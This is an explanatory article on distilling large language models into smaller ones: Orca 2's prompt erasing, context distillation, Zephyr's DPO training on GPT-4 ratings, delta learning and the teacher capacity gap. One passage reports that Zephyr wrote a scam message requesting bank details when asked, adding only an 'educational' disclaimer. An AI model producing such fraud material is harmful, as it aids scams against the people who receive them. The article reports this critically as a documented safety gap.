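The first Orca had 13 billion parameters and started from LLaMA. Its training data contained 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, with prompts from FLAN-v2, a large public collection of language tasks. *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Acharya, Velasquez and Song, 2024) reports that Orca more than doubled Vicuna-13B's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. On AGIEval, which takes its questions from exams such as the SAT and the law school admission test, it scored 42% higher than Vicuna. Orca matched ChatGPT on Big-Bench Hard but trailed GPT-4.

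Explanations may not account for all of this gain. Orca had about 85 times as many training examples as Vicuna, and its prompts came from language tasks that resemble benchmark questions more closely than users' chats do. Other developers still adopted the method, including those of the StableBeluga and Dolphin models.

### Choosing a strategy for a smaller model

Explanation tuning combines instructions and tasks freely, and some combinations work badly. Mitra and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which GPT-4 has to put five sentences of a story in order:

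1. A man is scared until he learns that a woman is unhurt.
2. He often sees terrible accidents, and they upset him.
3. One day he is called to the scene of an accident.
4. Bruce is a police officer who deals with traffic accidents.
5. He recognizes the car of his friend Tanya.

The right order is 4-2-3-5-1. GPT-4 found it with only one of four system instructions:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Order it gave |
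|---|---|
| None | 4-3-1-5-2 |
| Reason step by step | 4-3-5-2-1 |
| Answer, then explain | 4-3-1-5-2 |
| Follow a procedure written for this task | 4-2-3-5-1 |

When GPT-4 answered before explaining, its explanation put the story in the right order, but the sentence numbers it had already written were wrong. An explanation that comes after the answer cannot improve that answer. The instructions that worked were to identify the story's theme, look for causes and effects, find the opening sentence, arrange the rest, and only then write the numbers.

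Even when several kinds of answer are correct, a developer still has to choose which kind to train on. GPT-4 may be able to answer a question directly where a much smaller model needs to write out the steps. A student trained to copy the direct answer then learns a method it cannot carry out reliably. This is one case of a more general mismatch between strong teachers and weak students. Mitra and colleagues conclude that the best strategy for a small model may differ from its teacher's.

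The researchers therefore wanted Orca 2 to learn several strategies and when to use each. These included answering directly, working step by step, and first recalling relevant facts or extracting the relevant parts of a text. The researchers call choosing among these strategies "cautious reasoning".

### From task to erased prompt

The researchers built the training data in four steps:

1. **Collect varied tasks.** They took about 602,000 prompts from 1,448 FLAN-v2 tasks and sorted the tasks by hand into 23 categories and 126 subcategories.
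2. **Choose a strategy for each kind of task.** Orca's own performance guided the choice.
3. **Get the teacher's answers.** They wrote a system instruction for each subcategory that told the teacher how to proceed. This step could involve very detailed instructions or several calls to the teacher.
4. **Erase the prompt.** They replaced the detailed instruction with a generic one before training the student.

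The generic instruction tells the model that it is Orca, a cautious, helpful and harmless assistant that follows instructions carefully, but doesn't explain how to solve the task. For the story puzzle, the student sees this instruction, the five scrambled sentences and GPT-4's full answer, which starts with the theme and ends with the right order. It doesn't see the procedure that GPT-4 followed, so it has to learn to start with the theme whenever it is given this kind of puzzle. The researchers made 5,000 such examples, mixed them into the rest of the data and tested Orca 2 on separate stories to see how well the method can specialize a model for one task.

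In the loss, erasing changes a single symbol. The teacher still writes y after reading the detailed instruction s, but the student reads the generic instruction g:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | g, x)

This matters because users rarely supply a good procedure. If a student sees s during training, it may learn to reason carefully only when told to. Removing s means the student has to infer the right approach from the prompt.

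The formula also shows why the developers had to settle on one strategy per kind of task. Suppose that they had asked for a direct answer to half of the story puzzles and a step-by-step answer to the other half, then erased both instructions. The student could not tell the halves apart, and the lowest loss would go to one that chose between the two strategies at random:

p(y | g, x) = ½ q(y | s₁, x) + ½ q(y | s₂, x)

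where q is the teacher's probability, and s₁ and s₂ are the two instructions. Half of its answers would then use the worse strategy. When all tasks in a subcategory share an instruction, the prompt itself reveals which strategy to use.

### Prompt erasing compared with context distillation

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already trained a model to behave as if it had read a text that it no longer sees, a method they called context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The text was a prompt of 14 conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Such a prompt improves a base model's behavior, but it takes up space and computing time with every request.

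Ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would not have the same effect. Askell and colleagues explain the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list has learned that such lists are common, but it does not expect its next text to start with 64. To capture the effect of reading the prompt, they minimized

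KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large collection, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. The original model thus acts as a teacher that can see the prompt, and the student has to make the same predictions without it. On many tests the result was about as good as using the prompt. People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, so the student may have lost a little.

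Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to task instructions and reasoning. They tested an 11-billion-parameter model on ten language tasks, scoring its answers by their word overlap with reference answers. The model scored 43.4 with instructions and examples in its prompt and 9.0 without them. After context distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, keeping about 75% of the 34.4-point gain from the prompt while reading 11 times fewer tokens.

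For arithmetic, Snell and colleagues removed the teacher's written steps, as well as its instructions, from the student's training. The teacher was a small model that could add eight-digit numbers only by writing out the steps, and the student was a copy trained to give the sum directly. The student's accuracy rose from 0% to 95%, slightly above the teacher's 93% with the steps. A larger general model improved only from 1% to 17% on the same task.

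Orca 2's developers kept the reasoning in the answer because a small model can use the written steps to reach a result that it could not produce directly. Snell and colleagues removed the reasoning because they wanted shorter answers that took less compute to generate, so their student had to do the same work internally.

Prompt erasing is mathematically close to context distillation, since it moves the student's distribution p(y | g, x) toward the teacher's q(y | s, x). Orca 2's erased instruction varies with the type of task, whereas Askell and colleagues used one fixed prompt for every input. They also trained their student to match the teacher's token probabilities, while Orca 2 learned from text alone.

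Methods other than prompt erasing can also use a larger teacher. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes running a 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt, storing its 50 most probable next tokens at each position, and using these records to train models of all sizes.

More recently, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined context distillation with on-policy distillation. The student answers without the context, and the teacher scores the answer with the context. Training minimizes KL(p ‖ q), where p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's. This penalizes the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability. It penalizes the student less than KL(q ‖ p) would for failing to cover everything the teacher might have written, which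 a small model may lack the capacity to do.

In one experiment, they distilled a system prompt for medical exam questions into Llama-3.2-3B, with a frozen copy of the same model as the teacher. Accuracy was 59.4% without the prompt and 66.4% with it. It rose to 71.0% after ordinary context distillation and to 76.3% after distillation on the student's own answers. On a task of spotting statements that violate safety standards, the two kinds of distillation scored about the same for this model, at 83.3% and 83.1%.

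Another experiment by Ye and colleagues supports Orca 2's argument about strategy. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved mathematics problems and wrote down general lessons from them, such as looking for repeating patterns in remainders. These notes helped the model that wrote them but could lower accuracy when placed in the prompts of smaller Qwen3 models. The smaller models improved when the large model read the notes and graded their answers. Advice that helps a large model can thus hurt a small one, even when the small one can learn from the behavior that the advice produces.

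### How Orca 2 was trained and what it gained

Orca 2 started from LLaMA-2, in versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained it first on the original FLAN-v2 answers, then on ChatGPT's, and finally on GPT-4's, an order they call progressive learning. They trained the larger version on 32 A100 processors.

| Training data, in order | Passes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-v2 tasks with their original answers | 1 | 17 |
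| 5 million ChatGPT answers from the first Orca | 3 | 40 |
| 1 million GPT-4 answers from the first Orca, plus 817,000 new examples | 4 | 23 |

Besides the 602,000 FLAN-v2 prompts, the new examples included about 160,000 mathematics problems, 55,000 prompts with worked examples, and 2,000 doctor-patient conversations to summarize. The new examples made up 45% of the data in the last stage, so most of Orca 2's training data still came from its predecessor's training set.

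Mitra and colleagues tested all models without worked examples in the prompt. LLaMA-2-Chat is Meta's assistant, trained from the same base models as Orca 2.

| Model | GSM8K | ARC Challenge | AGIEval | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2-13B | 59.14 | 83.36 | 49.93 | 57.73 | 6.15 |
| First Orca (13B) | 26.46 | 74.74 | 45.69 | 53.80 | 5.92 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | 25.09 | 61.18 | 38.85 | 49.14 | 6.64 |
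| LLaMA-2-Chat-70B | 52.01 | 67.66 | 46.70 | 58.54 | 6.82 |
| ChatGPT | 79.38 | 84.73 | 53.13 | 68.92 | 8.01 |

The largest gain is on GSM8K, where Orca-2-13B scored 59.14 and LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 25.09. But Orca 2's mathematics data included problems from GSM8K's training set, which makes the test in-domain, meaning that the model had trained on similar questions but not on the test questions themselves. The first Orca, which was trained on 6 million explained answers but not on this set of mathematics problems, scored 26.46. Its base model was also weaker, so training on these problems may not explain the whole difference. ARC was also in-domain for Orca 2.

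AGIEval and MMLU are fairer tests because the researchers did not knowingly train on either. On AGIEval, Orca-2-13B scored 11 points higher than LLaMA-2-Chat-13B and also beat LLaMA-2-Chat-70B. This is good evidence of better reasoning, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from prompt erasing and how much from the teachers, the prompts and the amount of data.

In one of the paper's examples, John puts a ball in a box and leaves, then Mark moves it to a basket and leaves, and neither knows what happened in his absence. When asked where each of them thinks the ball is, Orca-2-13B answered that John would say the box and Mark the basket, while ChatGPT answered that both would say the box.

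### Weaker chat, unsupported claims and no new knowledge

Orca 2 was weaker at chat than at reasoning. On MT-Bench, Orca-2-13B scored 6.15, below LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's 6.64. Earlier imitation models had been better at chat than at reasoning.

Mitra and colleagues point out that Orca 2's training data contained no conversations, and that its score fell from 6.69 on opening questions to 5.60 on follow-ups. LLaMA-2-Chat's score fell by almost as much, from 7.17 to 6.11, and Orca 2 was already about half a point behind it on the opening questions, so the lack of conversations in its training data does not explain why Orca 2 trailed.

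Using the generic "cautious" instruction in testing instead of an empty system message also had mixed effects. Orca-2-13B's GSM8K score rose from 59.14 to 65.73, apparently because part of the careful reasoning had become tied to the instruction that accompanied it in training. But accuracy on ARC's easier questions fell from 92.85% to 85.31%, and the MT-Bench score dropped to 5.72.

The cautious instruction did the most damage in summaries. GPT-4 checked whether the models' answers contained claims that the source text did not support. With an empty system message, Orca-2-13B's hallucination rate averaged 11.0% over three tests, compared with 47.5% for LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. With the cautious instruction, Orca-2-13B's average rose to 29.0%, and its rate on meeting summaries rose from 11.7% to 48.9%. The researchers read some of these answers and found that the model drew its own conclusions from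 the text and presented them as part of it. Many of the added claims were true. Drawing conclusions this way helps with mathematics problems but can be a fault in tasks that require staying close to a source.

Mitra and colleagues, who developed Orca 2, write that this kind of training can improve how a small model reasons but does not expand its store of facts. The MMLU results fit this view better when Orca-2-13B is compared with LLaMA-2's published score of 54.8, which was measured with worked examples in the prompt. Orca-2-13B leads that score by only 2.9 points, compared with 8.6 points over LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Mitra and colleagues also warn that Orca 2 benefits less from worked examples than other models do, so testing without them favors it.

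They suggest using such a model to reason over information supplied in the prompt. Context distillation is another way around the limit, because the context can contain the missing facts. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) uses it to teach a model new facts from raw documents.

### AgentInstruct and later explanation data

Later developers continued to train on worked-out answers, and since 2025 many have used the much longer reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft next automated the writing of tasks as well as answers. In *AgentInstruct*, Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2024) started from raw material such as textbook chapters, web articles and program code instead of existing prompts. A series of agents (language models with assigned roles and sometimes tools such as a search engine or calculator) turned this material into training examples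 for 17 skills.

The process has three stages, which one of the paper's examples illustrates. First, an agent rewrites a web article about uric acid as a short argument that high levels may increase the risk of heart disease. Another agent, assigned one of 43 types of reading question, then writes a question about which of five statements would most strengthen the argument. Finally, one agent suggests making the question harder by adding a tempting wrong option, and another writes that option. The student trains on the finished prompts and answers without seeing the agents' instructions, so the effect is similar to that of prompt erasing.

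The agents produced about 22 million examples. The researchers added 3.8 million older ones, including data from both earlier Orca models, and trained Mistral-7B on the combined set to make Orca-3. They also trained Mistral-7B on the older data alone and called the result Orca-2.5, so comparing the two models shows what the new data contributed.

| Model | GSM8K | AGIEval | MMLU | GPQA | MT-Bench |
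|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 54.06 | 40.52 | 58.61 | 29.46 | 7.53 |
| Orca-2.5 | 74.30 | 42.71 | 60.34 | 27.68 | 7.15 |
| Orca-3 | 83.09 | 56.80 | 69.95 | 28.12 | 8.20 |
| GPT-4 | 86.88 | 61.99 | 67.07 | 33.93 | 9.04 |

Orca-3 improved on Orca-2.5 in every column and closed the gap in chat that had remained since Orca 2. It was trained on almost seven times as much data, so the improvement does not show that agents write better examples than the older methods. Training took 200 hours on 152 A100 processors, about 12 times the processor time used for Orca-2-13B, even though Orca-3 is the smaller model.

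The rise of almost 10 points on MMLU seems to conflict with the view that such training adds no knowledge. Some of the source material came from textbooks, so the examples may have taught facts as well as skills. Orca-3 hardly improved on GPQA's difficult science questions and stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its apparent lead over GPT-4 on MMLU is doubtful because GPT-4 had scored 80.61 in the Orca 2 tests. The difference between GPT-4's two scores probably comes from the version of GPT-4 or how the researchers ran the test.

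*AgentInstruct* also tests the advice to use small models for reasoning over supplied text. The researchers asked medical questions with and without relevant documents in the prompt. The documents lowered Orca-2.5's average accuracy from 51.9% to 43.6%, so training on explained answers had not taught it to use the documents well. Orca-3, whose training data included practice in answering from retrieved documents on non-medical subjects, improved from 56.2% to 64.3%. However, teaching each such skill requires its own set of agents, and Mitra and colleagues note that people still have to design these agents.

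## Learning from a teacher's preferences in Zephyr

The Orca models learned by imitating a teacher's responses. This kind of fine-tuning treats every response as a target, so it cannot show the student that one answer is worse than another. A teacher can supply this information by grading responses, which can come from many models, including weak ones. In 2023 a team at Hugging Face built Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning the base model Mistral-7B on filtered UltraChat conversations, then training it on GPT-4's ratings of other models' responses.

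### How GPT-4 graded the responses in UltraFeedback

The ratings came from *UltraFeedback*, a public dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six sources, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 and ChatGPT to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. To vary the responses further, they added system prompts that stressed qualities such as honesty or helpfulness. The models wrote about 256,000 responses in total.

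GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (including whether it expressed uncertainty) and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four responses at once and asked for a reason with every score. The models that wrote the responses included several sizes from the same family. Such models tend to write alike but differ in ability, so a student is less likely to learn to associate a writing style with quality.

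To check these scores, Cui and colleagues used them alone to train a reward model, which predicts how good a response is. On four datasets of human comparisons, the model picked the response that people preferred 66.8% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%, and the best earlier open model tested on all four reached 60.1%. GPT-4's scores therefore reflect human preferences only roughly.

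Tunstall and colleagues used the scores to pair responses. For each prompt, they took the response with the highest average score as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. If the averages are 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 1.5, the student may be trained to prefer the 4.5 response to the 4.25 one, which is nearly as good. They chose at random instead of always rejecting the worst response because they wanted more varied and more difficult comparisons.

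### From ratings to a training objective

Developers used to fit a reward model r(x, y) to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the student to write responses with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with a single loss on a fixed dataset. The method is called distilled DPO (dDPO) when the preferences come from a teacher.

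The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which links rewards to preferences. The probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ is

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. For each prompt, reinforcement learning looks for the student p that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where E is the average over the student's responses, and p_ref is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage. The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from that copy. Now define a new distribution

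p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log (p*(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this reward into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on the student, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best possible student. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because there are far too many possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) appears in both, so it cancels. With the student in training, p, in place of p*, the loss for one pair is

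L = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x))])

Computing it takes only the probabilities that the student and its frozen copy give to the two responses. The student writes nothing during training.

Zephyr's developers set β to 0.1. Suppose that the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as before this stage, and −1 for the rejected one, which makes it 0.37 times as probable. Then

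- the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3
- the modeled preference for the chosen response is σ(0.3) = 0.574
- the loss is −ln σ(0.3), or about 0.554

Before training, both log-ratios are zero, the modeled preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, in proportion to σ(−margin). This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in the example and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the student already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1. The loss can therefore fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable.

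### What each stage added to Zephyr

Tunstall and colleagues tested the stages separately, with one pass over the data in each.

| Training after Mistral-7B's pretraining | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| dSFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then dSFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| dSFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.1% |

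DPO after dSFT gave the best result on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain over dSFT alone is well within the margin of error of about 1.2 points. The final Zephyr model was trained with three passes of DPO and reached 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

On MT-Bench, the final Zephyr model scored 7.34, compared with 6.86 for Llama2-Chat-70B, an assistant ten times its size that Meta had trained with human feedback. Llama2-Chat-70B was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, at 92.7%, and far ahead on MMLU, at 69.8% to Zephyr's 61.4%. GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, so those scores may overstate Zephyr's quality. Zephyr's 57.4% on TruthfulQA is also hard to interpret, because UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from that benchmark.

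### Why contrasting answers helped when imitating them did not

Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's best responses lowered the MT-Bench score, although the same responses helped when the student learned to prefer them to others. One likely reason is that if four weak models answered a prompt, even the best answer may be worse than what the student would have written. Fine-tuning makes everything in that answer more probable, including its faults. DPO trains on a better and a worse response together, so the effects of features they share largely cancel, and the student learns mainly from what sets the better one apart.

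*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect by counting bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 per response. After fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the original average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The student learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but nothing in the data showed it how many to write.

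The researchers found a similar pattern with answer quality. They removed all UltraFeedback responses written by models about as good as their Llama 3 students or better. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it to 64.5.

DPO alone failed on Mistral-7B because the base model had not learned the chat format. In one example, the model solved a riddle about a race, then kept printing the markers that separate turns. Both responses in a preference pair follow the format, so the contrast between them probably teaches a student little about it.

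A student can also have trouble when the chosen responses are very unlike its own. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained small students on a larger model's correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. DPO matched or beat fine-tuning for most of them. But Gemma-2-2B, which gave the correct solutions a very low probability before training, scored only 4.3% on a set of competition problems after DPO. Fine-tuning it on solutions to easy problems before DPO raised the score to 17.1%. For three students that already gave the solutions a fairly high probability, this extra stage changed the score by at most three points.

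### Overfitting, mathematics and safety

After one pass of DPO, Zephyr ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting. Yet further passes did not harm its chat scores, and the best model was trained with one pass of dSFT and three of DPO. When Tunstall and colleagues used more than one pass of dSFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

They do not explain this. It may be partly because training accuracy measures only which response in each pair gained more probability, which is a poor guide to the text a student writes. Pairs with wide margins also produce small updates, which may also limit the damage. The *Olmo 3* team, by contrast, found that stopping early was important in preference training and made only one pass.

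Zephyr remained much weaker than commercial models at mathematics and coding. In one example from the paper, which the developers picked to show the benefit of DPO, a company spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. The dSFT model gave the total as $16,000, and Zephyr correctly gave $12,000. When asked about a third year at half the second year's amount, Zephyr correctly answered $2,000 but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000. GPT-4 had rated the training responses on general qualities, and no program had checked their calculations, so the ratings were probably a weak signal of correct arithmetic.

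Tunstall and colleagues wanted to make the model helpful and explicitly left safety out of their study. They wrote that suitable safety data is harder to produce by distillation. None of GPT-4's four criteria covers harm, so a useful answer to a harmful request could score higher than a refusal. When asked for a scam text message, both the dSFT model and Zephyr wrote one that requested bank details, and Zephyr added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues suggested adding adversarial prompts to the preference data.

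### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

UltraFeedback required 17 models and a judge. Delta learning needs only two models and no judge, because the developer always treats the larger model's response as the chosen one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two responses. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proposed that this difference can improve a student even when neither response is as good as the student's own.

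They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that had been fine-tuned but not trained on preferences. The institute's own preference data used responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o ratings. They replaced it with pairs in which Qwen2.5-3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B every rejected one. Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o also preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

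A simplified mathematical analysis suggests why weak teachers can be enough. Each model is represented as a direction in space, and its quality is the cosine of its angle to a perfect model. If the student has a cosine of 0.6 and the two teachers have 0.3 and 0.1, a student that fully imitated the better teacher would fall to 0.3. But subtracting the weaker teacher's unit vector from the stronger one's leaves a vector with a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 toward the perfect model, so a step along that vector can improve the student. The teachers' errors add noise, but in a space with many dimensions they are mostly unrelated to the student's errors. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proved that, in this setting, the student improves with high probability for most pairs of teachers.

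In their experiments with language models, gains grew with the quality difference up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. But when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, the student got worse, and both responses became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

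The *Olmo 3* developers turned to delta learning after imitating Qwen3-32B stopped improving their reasoning model. They built 200,000 pairs, using Qwen3-32B's answers as the chosen responses and those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones. For the 7-billion-parameter version, this raised the score on AIME 2025 from 57.6% to 62.7% and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8% to 75.1%. Scores on the easier MATH problems and on IFEval each fell by two points. Such datasets may be larger than necessary. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

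Later evidence is less favorable. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared data from single pairs of models with an existing dataset in which an AI judge had ranked many models' responses to the same prompts. The judged dataset raised a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

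They trace the problem to writing habits. Suppose that a feature such as bold text appears in a share s₁ of the stronger model's responses and s₂ of the weaker model's. A student that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |s₁ − s₂|

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%, so the student can lower its loss considerably by using more bold text. Adding more data from the same two models does not remove this shortcut. Length can be a similar shortcut, since Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B.

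Drawing the pairs from nine models, still without a judge, weakened the effect. Three of four students improved more than with single pairs, and Gemma-2-2B's average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but judged data still worked better. The two groups used different students and prompts, which may explain why only Geng, Ivison and colleagues matched judged data with a single pair. *Olmo 3* combined delta pairs with judged pairs for its ordinary chat model and found that using both worked better than using either alone.

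### Feedback on the student's own responses

Other models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so some of the training teaches Zephyr to avoid mistakes it would never make. The alternative is on-policy data, where the student writes several responses and a judge ranks them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that repeated judging during training can be expensive, and developers can instead generate one batch of responses beforehand.

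*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Zephyr's dSFT model and two other students. The same small preference model, PairRM, labeled all the pairs. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Preference data | Zephyr (dSFT only) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 27.7% | 6.0% |
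| Own responses | 13.7% | 34.0% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback twice | 23.8% | 27.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then own responses | 33.3% | 40.6% | 4.9% |
| Own responses twice | 19.2% | 44.5% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, the strongest student at the start, always gained more from its own responses, while Zephyr needed to train on UltraFeedback first. Sun and colleagues argue that a weak student seldom writes a good response, so it learns little from rankings of its own attempts and first needs varied examples from other models. Once it can write good responses, they argue, comparing them helps more. To decide which data to use, they have the judge compare the student's responses with the ready-made ones, then train the student on whichever set wins more often. This rule picked the better data in most of their tests. It failed for a Zephyr model that had already trained on its own responses but gained more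 from UltraFeedback.

*CroCo* (2026), which studies preference training across languages, also supports training a student on its own responses. Doing so improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings, while training on pairs written by a smaller model often brought no gain and never more than 1.7 points.

When a teacher writes the chosen responses, the developer has to decide only where the rejected ones come from. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen2.5 students with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics. For programming, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, and every rejected response had failed at least one test. Students trained on rejected responses from smaller models did better than students trained on their own failures, at every size and on both kinds of task. For the 14-billion-parameter student, switching from its own failures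 to those of a one-billion-parameter Llama model raised programming accuracy from 59.7% to 63.3%. Running the smaller models also took only 1% to 50% of the compute.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a student's own wrong answers are often near misses, too similar to the correct answer to provide much contrast. They also drew eight wrong answers per prompt from the same small model and varied only which one they used. Favoring answers to which the student assigned low probability gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for high-probability answers. But an improbable answer still has to resemble the task. For most students, random text of the same length was hardly better than continued fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers alone, whereas wrong programs written for other prompts helped students of every size.

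## When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Past a certain point, a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. Developers can run into it because they often pick the strongest teacher they can get, assuming that better answers make a better student. Orca 2 guards against one form of the gap by choosing reasoning strategies that suit a small model.

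There are three main explanations. The student may be too small to represent what the teacher does. If so, a larger student should learn well from the same answers, and rewording them should not help the small one. Alternatively, the student may assign low probability to the teacher's text, so that much of the training goes into learning unfamiliar wording. Rewriting the same content in more familiar wording should then help. Finally, the student may only appear worse because the test rewards something other than quality, such as length. A different judge, or a test with fixed answers, should then rank the teachers differently.

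### Five students and twenty teachers

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu and colleagues compared 20 teachers on five base models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Nineteen of the teachers were open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Each answered the same 100,000 Magpie instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of each base model on each teacher's answers. They tested the twentieth teacher, GPT-4, in a smaller comparison. Each score below is the mean of the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the ordinary win rate on Arena-Hard.

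| Student | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B | Llama-3.1 70B | Llama-3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

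Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than the larger Gemma-2-27b-it for four of the five students, and Llama-3.1-70B was a better teacher than Llama-3.1-405B for four of the five. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox.

The Qwen2.5 columns show the opposite, since every student did better with the 72-billion-parameter teacher than with the 7-billion-parameter one. But four of the five students did worse with the 32-billion-parameter teacher than with the 7-billion-parameter one. Teacher size alone therefore cannot explain the results, because if the students were too small for large teachers, they should have done even worse with the 72-billion-parameter model.

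Some of the differences may also be noise. When the researchers trained the Minitron student on four different samples of 80,000 instructions, its score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4. The gaps between the two Llama teachers are at most 0.7 points, so they could easily be due to chance. The Gemma gaps of 1.4 to 1.7 points for three of the students are more likely to be real. With a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, the order of the Gemma teachers reversed, though only by 25.0 to 24.0. With the same student, Llama-3.1-70B still beat the 405-billion-parameter version by 17.9 to 16.3.

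Two students did best with a very small teacher, an assistant built on the same base model as the student. Gemma-2-2B scored 12.9 with answers from Gemma-2-2b-it, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.8 with answers from its own assistant version. This fits the idea that familiar text is easier to learn from, but it has little practical use, because a developer who already has that assistant does not need to train another.

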